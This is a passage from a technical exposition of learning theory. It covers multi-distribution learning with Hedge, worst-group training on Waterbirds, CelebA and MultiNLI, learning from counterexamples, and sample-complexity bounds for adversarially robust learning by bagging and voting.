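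In the earlier example with two populations, the learner might start with h_A. The weight of B then rises, so the learner switches to h_B, which brings the weights back into balance. The learner keeps alternating between the two hypotheses, and the output is the fair coin between them.

The rule for changing the weights is called Hedge, and Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced it in a 1997 paper that also applied it to boosting. To see why it works, suppose the estimated errors are exact, and let e be the average error that the selected hypotheses had on the mixtures of their own rounds. Each round multiplies the total weight by at most exp(s·error + s²), where the error is the one on that round's mixture. If the weights start at 1, the total after T rounds is at most k·exp(sTe + s²T). A population on which the hypotheses had an average error a has a weight of exp(sTa), which cannot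 exceed the total. Therefore

a ≤ e + s + ln(k)/(sT).

With k = 20, s = 0.01 and 30,000 rounds, no population's average error exceeds e by more than 0.02. And e is low because the learner picks a hypothesis that does at least as well on each mixture as the best single hypothesis, which does at least as well on every mixture as on its worst population.

If the learner drew new data in every round, it would need on the order of d_VC/ε² examples to choose each hypothesis, over on the order of 1/ε² rounds, which gives the ε⁴ in Awasthi and colleagues' bound. Zhang and colleagues instead keep a growing pool of examples and reuse it. Each population's share of the pool is proportional to the highest weight that population has had so far, and the algorithm adds examples only when some weight has at least doubled.

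The size of the pool is about (d_VC + k)/ε² times the sum of these highest weights. The weights in any one round add up to 1, but the sum of the highest weights could approach k if each population in turn held nearly all the weight. The main step in the proof rules this out. A population needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds for its weight to rise from 1/8 to 1/4, and at most eight populations can have a weight of 1/8 or more at the same time. Since the algorithm runs for only about ln(k)/ε² rounds, the number of populations that ever reach 1/4 is at most of order ln(k). A more detailed version of the argument covers smaller weights. Estimating the errors takes about k new examples per round, up to logarithmic factors, which adds k/ε² over the whole run.

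Peng independently proved almost the same bound by reducing the number of rounds. Hedge needs fewer rounds when errors differ less between populations. The algorithm first runs a cruder learner that keeps the errors within a narrow range, which cuts the rounds from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. It then uses the improved learner to narrow the range further. Peng's algorithm can take exponential time, whereas Zhang and colleagues' algorithm needs only a method for empirical risk minimisation.

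### Why a single hypothesis needs more data

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a learner that must output one member of the class can need on the order of d_VC·k/ε² examples, even if it can choose which populations to sample. Their proof uses a class of 2^d_VC hypotheses that are hard to tell apart. One of them, h*, is wrong half the time on every population. The rest form k equal groups. The members of group i are also wrong half the time on most populations, but with probability 1/2 + 4ε on population i. Only h* meets the target, so the learner has to find it.

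Members of group i are indistinguishable from h* on every other population, so the learner can rule them out only with examples from population i. The group has about 2^d_VC/k members, and many of them do as well as h* on a small sample by chance.

The proof exchanges the roles of h* and one member of the group. With m examples from population i, the exchange makes a typical sample at most exp(80ε√m + 40ε²m) times less likely. A learner that usually outputs h* must therefore output each member of the group with a probability that isn't much smaller. If m were far below d_VC/ε², these probabilities would add up to more than 1, which is impossible. The same reasoning applies to each of the k populations.

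A randomised learner can meet the target in this problem without any data. If it picks a hypothesis uniformly at random from the whole class, only about one pick in k comes from group i. Its error on population i is therefore 1/2 + 4ε/k, which for k = 20 is 0.2ε above the best possible. Mixing helps because the hypotheses have different weaknesses, so each weakness affects only a small share of the picks.

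In the example with 20 populations, allowing mixtures reduces the number of examples needed from on the order of 800,000 to on the order of 48,000. A larger set of possible outputs usually raises the estimation gap, but here it lowers the data requirement because the learner still has to match only the best single member. These figures illustrate growth rates rather than actual sample sizes. The lower bound applies only when ε is below 0.01, and its constant is 1/240,000, so at an ε just below 0.01 it proves only that about 83 examples are necessary.

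### Can a fixed classifier replace the mixture?

A fixed classifier would often be preferable to a randomised one, which can give the same person different answers on different days. But a single hypothesis drawn from the mixture can have a much higher error on some population than the mixture does. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an example with k populations of one input each and k hypotheses, each wrong on a different input. The uniform mixture has an expected error of 1/k on every population, while each hypothesis used alone has an error of 100% on one of them.

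A majority vote solves this example when k is at least 3, but votes don't always work as well as the mixture. A vote is wrong on an input only if at least half of the mixture is wrong there, so its error on a population is at most twice the mixture's. Doubling hardly matters if some member of the class is perfect, because the mixture's error is then close to zero, but if the best worst-case error is 20%, the vote's could be 40%.

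Larsen and colleagues prove that, in general, no efficient algorithm can produce a fast, fixed classifier that matches the mixture, under the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no efficient randomised algorithms. Their proof uses a set of inputs and many overlapping subsets of it. For each subset, there is one population in which every input is labelled 1 and another in which every input is labelled 0. A coin toss has an expected error of 50% on all these populations. A fixed classifier can match this only by answering 1 on exactly half of every subset, and finding out whether such a split exists is NP-hard. The difficulty remains even if the learner knows all the distributions.

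The proof depends on populations that disagree about the labels. If the input space is finite and the label probabilities at each input are the same in every population, Larsen and colleagues can convert a mixture into a fixed classifier with about k/ε² additional examples. They draw a hypothesis from the mixture separately for each input and always use its answer for that input. Over many inputs, the random choices average out, so the classifier's error on each population stays close to the mixture's. This can fail if a few inputs make up much of a population, so the algorithm uses the additional examples to find such inputs. For populations that disagree, they left open whether a slower algorithm could find a fixed classifier from about as few examples as a mixture needs.

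### Large networks that already fit every group

A richer class can also make training for the worst population nearly pointless. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, compared ordinary training, which minimises average loss, with worst-group training, which minimises the highest average loss of any group in the training data. They used three data sets in which a misleading clue usually agrees with the label:

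- Waterbirds combines photographs of birds with new backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond from dark hair. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 images.
- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions. The smallest group, implied sentences with such words, has 1,521 of 206,175 examples.

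They fine-tuned ResNet50, a standard image network, on the photographs and the language model BERT on the sentences. They then repeated the comparison with two methods that keep a network from fitting its training data perfectly: a much stronger penalty on large weights and stopping training early. All accuracies in the table are on test data.

| Data | Method | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, worst-group training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, worst-group training |
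|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
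| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Under the standard settings, worst-group training made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues report no improvement at all, although their figures show a gain of 16.9 points on Waterbirds. They attribute the lack of improvement to both methods reaching at least 99% training accuracy in every group. The adversary has nothing to exploit on the training set, because one network already does well on all the groups. The low worst-group accuracy on test data is then almost entirely a failure to generalise, which reweighting the training loss does little to correct.

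The penalty and early stopping restrict which functions the network can reach, so it can no longer fit every group perfectly. Ordinary training then gives up accuracy on the small groups. On Waterbirds with early stopping, ordinary training reached only 7.1% training accuracy on the worst group, compared with 74.2% for worst-group training. Training and test accuracy are also closer with these restrictions, so much of the advantage carries over to new data. The stronger penalty did not help BERT, which improved only with early stopping.

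Compared with ordinary training under the standard settings, worst-group training with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by 26.0 points on Waterbirds, 47.2 on CelebA and 12.0 on MultiNLI. It also lowered average accuracy by 4.1, 3.0 and 1.1 points respectively.

Small groups remain hard to learn even with regularisation. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test data for the smallest group but by only 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant, so that training gives more weight to groups on which the model will probably generalise badly. Unlike the learner in Zhang and colleagues' theorem, they worked with fixed data sets and could not request more photographs of waterbirds on land.

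### Learning from counterexamples

Reweighting makes a learner focus on the populations where it does badly. A learner could save even more data if it could ask directly for examples of its own mistakes. Głuch and Urbanke analyse such a learner in *Exponential Separation between Two Learning Models and Adversarial Robustness* (NeurIPS 2021). The learner proposes a classifier, and a teacher returns a correctly labelled example drawn at random from D, restricted to the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The analysis assumes that some classifier in the class makes no mistakes.

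Ordinary examples become less informative as a classifier improves. At an error of 0.1%, a learner sees about a thousand examples for every mistake, which is why reaching error ε usually requires on the order of d_VC/ε examples. But every counterexample reveals a mistake, so about d_VC counterexamples are enough to find a second hypothesis that is right on at least half of the region where the first one fails. If the learner could use the second hypothesis in that region and the first one everywhere else, its error would halve, and ten repetitions would reduce it about a thousandfold.

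The learner cannot do exactly this because it doesn't know where the region is. If it did, it could reverse its answers there. Głuch and Urbanke's algorithm uses a vote instead. Each new hypothesis has to fit counterexamples to the current vote without making the vote worse on inputs it already gets right. To find such inputs, the algorithm reverses the vote's answer wherever the vote has a particular margin and asks for counterexamples to the altered classifier. It also caps the margins, because otherwise they could keep growing on some inputs the vote gets wrong.

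The algorithm needs on the order of (d_VC + log(1/δ))·log⁹(1/ε) counterexamples. For small enough ε, this is exponentially better than d_VC/ε in its dependence on ε. Ignoring constants, though, log⁹(1/ε) is smaller than 1/ε only when ε is below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. At ε = 1%, log⁹(1/ε) is about 25 million, while 1/ε is 100. The theorem proves that counterexamples change the rate of learning, and the simple halving argument is a reason to think a much lower power might be possible.

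Głuch and Urbanke relate their theorem to a finding by David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele that adversarial training improves standard accuracy if the perturbed images could still have come from the data distribution. Such images resemble counterexamples, so the theorem offers one explanation for the improvement. Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge that the resemblance is imperfect, because an attack need not find mistakes in the same proportions as they occur in D.

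Noisy labels would also weaken the explanation. If 1% of labels are wrong and a classifier makes no other errors, every counterexample it receives has a wrong label.

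## Why does a vote over hypotheses help against perturbed inputs, and how much data does it need?

An adversary who perturbs inputs can choose a different perturbation for every input, often from an infinite set, whereas one who picks among k populations has only k options. Against such an adversary, a learner that must output a member of its class can fail even when some member is perfectly robust. A vote over the same class succeeds, and in the worst case it needs the same order of data as ordinary learning.

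### A class on which every proper learner fails

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) constructs a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly. A small version has 300 inputs, all with label 1 and spaced so that their perturbation sets don't overlap. Every hypothesis outputs 1 at all 300 inputs but has 100 weak spots, which are single points where it outputs 0, each in the perturbation set of a different input. The class contains one hypothesis for each way of choosing 100 of the 300 inputs, and no two hypotheses share a weak spot.

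The VC dimension is 1 because no two points can receive all four combinations of outputs. If some hypothesis outputs 0 at both points, both are its weak spots, so every other hypothesis outputs 1 at both, and no hypothesis outputs 0 at only one of them. If no hypothesis outputs 0 at both points, the combination of two zeros is missing.

Now let the data distribution be uniform over 200 of the 300 inputs. One hypothesis has all its weak spots near the other 100 inputs, so it makes no robust errors. The learner sees 100 examples, all with label 1, so it learns only that those inputs occur. RERM picks a hypothesis with no weak spots near them. At least half of the 200 or more unseen inputs also occur, but the learner cannot tell which. On average, at least 50 of the hypothesis's 100 weak spots are near inputs that occur, so its average robust error is at least 25%.

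Here RERM's hypothesis makes no standard or robust errors on the sample. It also has perfect standard accuracy on the whole distribution, as does every hypothesis in the class. But the sample contains no information about robustness at the inputs outside it. Other proper learners do no better, because every hypothesis in the class has 100 weak spots, and a weak spot near a sampled input is certain to cause a robust error.

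Here d_VC is 1, but the VC dimension of the functions that record robust errors, which the opening section called v, is 100, because the weak spots can fall near any subset of 100 given inputs. This is consistent with the bound on v of roughly d_VC · log k for k perturbations per input, since each perturbation set here must contain more than 10^81 weak spots for every hypothesis to have its own.

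With about 1,500 examples, the learner would probably see all 200 inputs and find the robust hypothesis. But the construction works with 3m inputs for any m, and Montasser and colleagues combine the versions for every m into a single class, still of VC dimension 1. Hypotheses from one version output 0 on all the inputs of the others, so choosing from the wrong version doesn't help. For any proper learner and any number of examples, there is a distribution on which the learner's robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

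A vote avoids the problem with almost no data. In the small version, no two hypotheses are wrong at the same perturbed input, so a majority vote of any three is right everywhere. In the combined class, the learner also needs one example to find out which version it is facing.

### The first voting learner and its exponential bound

In the same paper, Montasser and colleagues prove that a learner that outputs a vote over hypotheses can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, whatever the perturbation sets. Suppose first that some hypothesis is perfectly robust. Their learner applies RERM to every group of about d_VC training examples and collects the resulting hypotheses. It then lists the perturbations of all the training examples. The list may be infinite, but the finite collection of hypotheses can distinguish only finitely many kinds of perturbation, so the learner keeps one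 of each kind.

About d_VC examples are enough to learn to an error below 1/3, so for any weighting of this shortened list, some collected hypothesis has a weighted error below 1/3. Boosting therefore produces a vote in which at least 5/9 of the hypotheses are right at every perturbation of every training example. A random selection of about d* of these hypotheses, where d* is the dual VC dimension, preserves the majority. The selection's size depends on d* because its vote shares must be close to those of the full vote at every input at once. This is a learning problem with the roles of hypotheses and inputs swapped, so the selected hypotheses are the sample.

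The proof bounds the error on new data using the fact that the final vote depends on only about s = d_VC · d* of the m training examples, the ones in the groups that produced its hypotheses. For any fixed choice of s examples, if the vote built from them has robust error above ε, the chance that it makes no robust errors on the other m − s examples is at most (1 − ε)^(m−s). There are at most m^s ways to choose the s examples, so when ε(m − s) is well above s · ln m, it is unlikely that any choice gives a vote with robust error above ε but no robust errors on the other examples. The sample complexity is therefore of order d_VC · d*/ε, up to a logarithmic factor.

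Since d* can be as large as 2^(d_VC+1) − 1, this bound is exponential in d_VC in the worst case. For d_VC = 10, d* can be 2,047 and s about 20,000. Guaranteeing a robust error of at most 10% then takes about 3 million examples, ignoring the constant in s. The learner is also too slow to be practical, because it applies RERM to every group of ten examples, and 3 million examples contain more than 10^58 such groups.

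Montasser and colleagues left open whether a linear dependence on d_VC was possible. They also suggested looking beyond RERM to improper methods such as bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging trains the same method on many random resamples of the training data and combines the resulting predictors by vote.

### Two bagging learners with the classical rates

Two preprints from 2026 prove that bagging closes the gap. Montasser published the first, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, in August. His learner picks a random number t between m/4 and m − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and runs RERM on them. It repeats this about d* times and outputs the majority vote. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri published a variant that keeps each training example with probability 1/2 and runs RERM on the examples it keeps.

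If some hypothesis is perfectly robust, both learners need on the order of (d_VC + log(1/δ))/ε examples. No learner can do better in the worst case, because robust learning is the same as ordinary learning when each perturbation set contains only the input itself. The table omits the δ terms and, in the first row, logarithmic factors. Its counts of RERM calls apply when some hypothesis is perfectly robust.

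| Learner | Examples, if some hypothesis is perfectly robust | Examples, if none is | Order of RERM calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues | d_VC · d*/ε | d_VC · d*/ε² | m^d_VC |
| Montasser | d_VC/ε | d_VC/ε², times a logarithmic factor | d* |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri | d_VC/ε | d_VC/ε² | m · d* |

With d_VC = 10, d* = 2,047 and ε = 1%, the first entry for examples is about 2 million and the two below it are each 1,000. The resampling runs are independent, so a computer can do them in parallel, whereas boosting must finish each round before starting the next.

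Both papers disclose that language models helped develop the proofs. The result for the case with a perfectly robust hypothesis has two independent proofs that use different arguments, and one is short enough to check by hand. The optimal rate for the case without such a hypothesis has one proof, which is longer and relies on a lemma from another 2026 preprint.

### Why one perturbation rarely fools half the voters

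An adversary can defeat a single RERM hypothesis by finding any perturbation that the hypothesis misclassifies. To defeat a vote, the adversary must find one perturbation that at least half of the voters misclassify. The vote can therefore be correct on every perturbation of an input even if each voter, trained on a different sample, misclassifies some of them.

Write h_S for the hypothesis that RERM returns on sample S. For an input x with label y, the two situations correspond to two quantities:

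- single hypothesis: average over S of [max over z in U(x) of 1{h_S(z) ≠ y}]
- vote: max over z in U(x) of [average over S of 1{h_S(z) ≠ y}]

Here 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. In the class with weak spots, with 100 examples and the worst choice of the 200 inputs, the single-hypothesis quantity averages at least 25% over inputs. The vote quantity would be tiny if different samples usually led RERM to different hypotheses, because each perturbation is a weak spot of only one hypothesis.

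Montasser proves that the vote quantity is small for every class, even if RERM's choices are less varied. Choose one perturbation φ(x) for every input x before drawing the sample. If the adversary must always use φ, the task becomes ordinary learning of the functions h(φ(x)), whose VC dimension is at most d_VC. RERM makes no robust errors on its own sample, so it makes none at the chosen perturbations of those examples. Its average error at φ(x) on new data is therefore of order d_VC/m, up to a logarithmic factor, by the classical theory.

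This holds for every φ chosen without looking at the sample. One such φ sends each x to the perturbation that the learned hypothesis gets wrong for the largest share of samples. It doesn't depend on the particular sample, because that share is determined by the distribution and m. With this φ, the average error equals the average of the vote quantity. The argument fails for a single hypothesis because the adversary's best φ then depends on the sample.

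A vote over many samples errs on an example only if the vote quantity there is at least 1/2. If that quantity averages 1% across examples, it can reach 1/2 on at most 2% of them. Montasser removes the logarithmic factor by using recent results about ordinary learning to bound the average of the quantity's square.

The learner has only one sample, so it must resample from it instead of drawing fresh samples. When a resample consists of m − 1 draws with replacement from m examples, it leaves out any given example with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%. The hypotheses trained without that example show how a vote would treat it if it were new.

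### At most 60 · d_VC mistakes

Hanneke and Shaeiri reach the same rate by counting subsets. Suppose the learner has m examples and some hypothesis makes no robust errors on them. For each of the 2^m subsets A of the examples, let h_A be the hypothesis that RERM returns on A. The idealised learner takes a majority vote of all these hypotheses.

To measure how well the vote generalises, remove each of the m examples in turn, form the vote from the other m − 1, and test it on the removed example. Let q be the number of tests in which the vote makes a robust error. The claim is that q is at most 60 · d_VC, however large m is.

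Each failed test i has a witness, a perturbation z_i at which the vote is wrong. The vote is over the hypotheses trained on subsets that omit example i, which are half of the 2^m subsets. At least half of these hypotheses are wrong at z_i, so at least a quarter of all subsets produce a hypothesis that is wrong there. Every subset that contains example i produces a hypothesis that is correct at z_i, because RERM fits every perturbation of every example it receives.

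Averaged over all subsets, h_A is therefore wrong at at least q/4 of the q witnesses. So for at least 1/16 of the subsets, h_A is wrong at q/5 or more witnesses. If the share were smaller, the average would be below q/4 even if h_A were wrong at all q witnesses for those subsets and at almost q/5 for the rest.

The witnesses are q fixed points, and a class of VC dimension d_VC can label them in at most (eq/d_VC)^d_VC ways when q is at least d_VC. The 2^m/16 or more subsets with many errors therefore share at most this many patterns, so some pattern with at least q/5 errors belongs to at least 2^m / (16 · (eq/d_VC)^d_VC) subsets.

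But a subset whose hypothesis is wrong at z_i must omit example i. All the subsets that share the pattern thus omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets do that. Combining the two counts gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 · (eq/d_VC)^d_VC.

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially, so q cannot be large. At q = 60 · d_VC, the left side is 4,096^d_VC, which already exceeds the right side, about 16 · 163^d_VC.

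For example, when d_VC = 1 and q = 60, the class can label the 60 points in at most 61 ways, so one pattern with at least 12 errors would belong to at least 1 in 976 subsets. Those subsets would all omit the same 12 examples, which is a contradiction because only 1 subset in 4,096 omits them.

We can also see this by counting bits. The errors reveal which examples the random selection omitted, so about q/4 errors would reveal about q/4 independent coin flips. But the error pattern comes from such a short list of possible patterns that it carries only about d_VC · log(q/d_VC) bits.

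A new test example plays the same role as a removed one, so with m training examples the vote's expected robust error is at most 60 · d_VC/(m + 1). For d_VC = 10, this bound needs 60,000 examples to guarantee an expected robust error of 1%, so the constant matters in practice even though the order is optimal.

#### From an average to a high probability

A learner with low expected error can still do very badly on an occasional sample. To make this unlikely, both papers adapt a technique that Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues published in 2023. For every t from about m/4 to m − 1, the learner forms a separate vote from the first t examples, then takes a majority over these votes. Each vote can be tested on the next example, which was not used to form it, and together these tests show that the average robust error of the votes is low with high probability. The combined majority fails on an example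 only if at least half of the separate votes fail there, so its robust error is at most twice their average.

### When no hypothesis is perfectly robust

The counting proof depends on RERM fitting every example in its subset. If no hypothesis fits them all, the step that links errors to omitted examples fails. In that case, Montasser uses a reduction from the 2019 paper. The learner finds the largest part of its sample that some hypothesis classifies robustly, then runs boosting on that part with bagging as the base learner. This introduces the logarithmic factor in the table.

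Hanneke and Shaeiri compare the examples that a random subset keeps with those it omits. On the kept examples, RERM makes no more robust errors than the best hypothesis for the whole sample. On the omitted ones it may make more, but the limited number of labelling patterns again restricts how many more. They then have to turn the votes into a classifier, and a simple majority is not good enough because it can double the error, as with separate populations.

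The learner keeps each input's score, which is the share of hypotheses that answer 1, and uses part of the data to choose a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a 1. Suppose an example has label 1 and its worst perturbation has a score of 0.7. The thresholds above 0.7, which are 30% of those between 0 and 1, misclassify it. The same calculation works for every example, so the robust error averaged over all thresholds equals the average share of hypotheses that are wrong at the worst perturbation. Some threshold does at least as well as this average, and finding a good one takes little data because thresholds have VC dimension 1.

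The learner spends about two thirds of its data on the scores and the rest on the threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, its robust error exceeds R_H, the lowest in the class, by at most a constant times

√(R_H · (d_VC + log(1/δ))/m) + (d_VC + log(1/δ))/m.

Ignoring the constant, the formula gives about 0.01 percentage points if R_H is zero, 0.13 if R_H is 1% and 0.58 if R_H is 25%, with 100,000 examples, d_VC = 10 and 95% confidence. The rate therefore moves smoothly from 1/ε to 1/ε² as the best hypothesis's error increases.

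### The price in training runs

Voting reduces the number of examples needed but requires more training runs. Montasser proves that for every d_VC, there are classes with d* = 2^(d_VC+1) − 1 on which a learner that can access the class only through RERM needs at least d* calls to it. With fewer calls, the learner can have robust error above 20% with probability at least 1/3, no matter how many examples it has. For d_VC = 10, that means at least 2,047 calls.

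In the hard classes, every input has a hidden bit b and a hidden list of hypotheses. A hypothesis answers b, unless it is on the list, in which case it gives the opposite answer. The correct label is b, and the one perfectly robust hypothesis is never on a list that the adversary can use. For d_VC = 1, each list has at most one entry, and d* is 3. Suppose RERM has returned hypotheses 1 and 2, and compare two inputs:

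| Input | Correct label | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Any other hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 1, list contains hypothesis 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bit 0, list contains hypothesis 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two hypotheses give the same pair of answers on both inputs, but the correct labels differ. A learner with only these two hypotheses can do no better than guess. A third hypothesis breaks the tie, and the majority of the three is right on both inputs.

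For larger d_VC, a list can hold up to 2^d_VC − 1 hypotheses, so the adversary can split any 2^(d_VC+1) − 2 returned hypotheses between two lists and create the same confusion. More examples don't help, because the inputs are divided into a very large number of separately scrambled blocks, and a test input almost always comes from a block the learner has never seen. The class is also so large that RERM is unlikely to return the perfectly robust hypothesis by luck.

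Ordinary learning has no such requirement, and Montasser notes that a vote of three hypotheses, each trained on separate data, reaches the optimal rate there. The lower bound also does not apply to a learner that can inspect the class directly, and for many common classes d* is far below its maximum. For a neural network with millions of parameters, however, even d* training runs could be impractical.

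### Exact minimisation and the best member of the class

Both theorems assume that the learner can perform RERM exactly. Montasser points out that robust learning is computationally efficient whenever RERM is, but adversarial training only approximates RERM. This matters particularly at the step of the counting proof that requires a hypothesis to be right at every perturbation of each example it was trained on. If adversarial training leaves some training images open to attack, we can no longer use their witnesses to tell which subsets omitted them.

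Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest combining adversarially trained networks in this way to improve robust accuracy on new images, but they report no experiments. This might help in cases like Mądry and colleagues' wide network, which was far less robust on test images than on training images.

The guarantee also compares the vote only with the best single member of the class, so if that member is poor, the vote may be poor too. In the example of alternating points in the plane, the best horizontal line has a robust error of 1/2. A majority vote over horizontal lines is another horizontal line, at the median height, so voting cannot reduce this error. The vote removes an estimation gap that proper learners can have, but it reduces the approximation gap only if its members make their errors in different places.

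The guarantee also does not bound standard error separately. When R_H is 40%, the theorem allows a standard error of 40% as well, even if another hypothesis in the class has zero standard error.

### Classes that already contain a substitute for the vote

For some classes, a proper learner can match the majority vote. A majority vote over thresholds on a line is itself a threshold, the median one, so the learner can output it and remain proper. Hanneke and Shaeiri generalise this with the projection number, the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any collection of hypotheses, some member of the class agrees with the collection's majority vote wherever less than a fraction 1/k of the collection disagrees with that vote.

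If some hypothesis is perfectly robust and the projection number k is finite, a proper learner needs on the order of (k · d_VC · log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples. The proof is nearly the same as before. If the substitute is wrong at a witness, at least 1/k of the hypotheses trained without that example are wrong there, and the same counting argument limits how often that can happen.

The class with weak spots has no finite projection number. In a large collection of its hypotheses, at most one fails to output 1 at any perturbed input, so the substitute would have to output 1 everywhere. Every hypothesis in the class has weak spots where it does not output 1, so none can serve as the substitute.

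### Allowing some tolerance in the perturbation radius

Before 2026, one way to get a bound roughly linear in d_VC was to weaken the comparison. Hassan Ashtiani, Vinayak Pathak and Ruth Urner proposed in 2023 that a learner facing perturbations of radius r should compete only with the best hypothesis at a larger radius, (1 + α)r. That hypothesis has to be right in a wider region than the learner does.

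According to Montasser, the best earlier bound of this kind, from a 2025 paper by the same three researchers, was of order

(d_VC · (log d_VC + p · log(1 + 1/α)) + log(1/δ))/ε,

up to logarithmic factors, where p is the input dimension. The term with p resembles the d_VC · log k examples that suffice for k perturbations per input, because a grid that approximates a ball of radius r to within αr has roughly (1 + 1/α)^p points. For CIFAR-10 images, with p = 3,072 and a tolerance of 10%, the factor that multiplies 1/ε is about 74,000 when d_VC is 10. The bagging bound replaces it with about 10 and needs no tolerance at all.

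Tolerance is still useful for learners that avoid a large vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite work showing that a modified RERM succeeds under extra geometric conditions, and that "almost proper" learners succeed without conditions on the class. But even with tolerance, fully proper learning remains impossible for some classes of VC dimension 1.

### The optimal rate for a given perturbation map

The classical rates are optimal for a learner that must handle every choice of perturbation sets, but a learner facing one particular choice may need far fewer examples. Montasser and colleagues give an extreme case in which the class contains every function, so d_VC is infinite on an infinite input space, but the adversary can turn any input into any other. Only a constant classifier can then classify every perturbed input correctly. If one does, all the labels are the same, and a single example shows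 which constant to use.

In 2022, the same three researchers found a learner that is optimal for each combination of class and perturbation map, and a complexity measure that determines which combinations are learnable. Montasser now proves that this measure is at most a constant times d_VC, which settles one of their conjectures. Another of their conjectures, that a dimension of this kind gives the optimal number of examples for each combination, remains open. Resolving it would show how much easier learning becomes when the perturbation sets are, for example, small balls around images rather than the intricate sets in the worst-case constructions.

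## When does robustness need more data than accuracy alone?

The classical rates of order d_VC/ε and d_VC/ε² give the amount of data needed on the hardest distribution for each task. On a particular distribution, ordinary learning can be much easier than its worst case while robust learning may not be, so the two tasks can need very different amounts of data even though their worst-case rates match.

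### Two Gaussian classes with an unknown centre

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study a distribution on which one example is enough for high standard accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yθ plus independent noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The learner doesn't know the vector θ. It has p coordinates and length √p, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in size.

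The simplest learner takes one example and stores yx, which equals θ plus noise. It classifies a new input by the sign of the input's dot product with the stored vector. Let p be 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image, and let σ be 4.8. The noise makes up 96% of the stored vector's squared length, but it mostly cancels in the dot product. For a new input with label +1, the dot product of θ with itself contributes about 3,072, while the terms that involve noise have a standard deviation of about 1,330. The sign is therefore right 98.9% of the time.

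An adversary who can change each coordinate by up to ρ = 0.5 makes every change in the harmful direction, so the changes don't cancel. Together they move the sum by about 6,000, almost twice the 3,072 that θ contributes, and robust accuracy falls to 1.4%. Relative to the spread of a coordinate, these changes are slightly smaller than changes of 8/255 to CIFAR-10 pixel values.

A learner with m examples can average the m vectors yx to reduce the noise. If the coordinates of θ are random draws from a standard Gaussian, the learner's best guess of θ is this average multiplied by m/(σ² + m). To the learner, new inputs then look like draws from two Gaussian classes centred at the guess and its negative. Bhagoji and colleagues' formula for two Gaussian classes gives the best robust classifier, which ignores every coordinate where the guess is smaller than ρ. The last column below gives its accuracy,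 which no learner can beat on average.

| Examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, plain average | Best possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 1.4% | 54.9% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 9.4% | 68.4% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 43.5% | 88.4% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 89.2% | 98.9% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

Always giving the same answer achieves 50% robust accuracy, and with one example even the best learner hardly does better. A learner that knew θ would make almost no robust errors. The loss therefore comes from error in estimating θ, which more data removes.

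#### Where the square root comes from

In the sum that decides the label, the contribution of θ grows in proportion to p and the noise in proportion to σ²√p. One example is therefore enough for high standard accuracy if σ² is at most a constant times √p.

Robustness requires more precise knowledge of each coordinate. While m is much smaller than σ², the coordinates of the learner's best guess have a typical size of about √m/σ. If all of them are at most ρ in absolute value, the adversary can subtract the guess from inputs with label +1 and add it to inputs with label −1. Both classes then look to the learner like the same Gaussian around zero, so no classifier it chooses can do better than chance. To do better, the learner needs √m/σ to reach about ρ, so m has to be about ρ²σ². With σ² of order √p, that is about ρ²√p examples, compared with one for standard accuracy.

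By the theorem, the expected robust error of any learner is at least (1 − 1/p)/2 if m is at most ρ²σ²/(8 ln p). The logarithm appears because the adversary has to erase every coordinate of the guess, and the largest of p Gaussian coordinates is about √(2 ln p) times the typical size. In the example with 3,072 coordinates and one training example, about 1.4% of the guess's coordinates exceed 0.5, and the best learner uses these to reach 54.9% robust accuracy.

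The adversary in this proof applies the same shift to every input with a given label and needs to know only the training examples, not the classifier. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the bound therefore also covers an adversary who can only change the test distribution, by moving the centres of the two classes by up to ρ per coordinate.

#### The number for 3,072 coordinates

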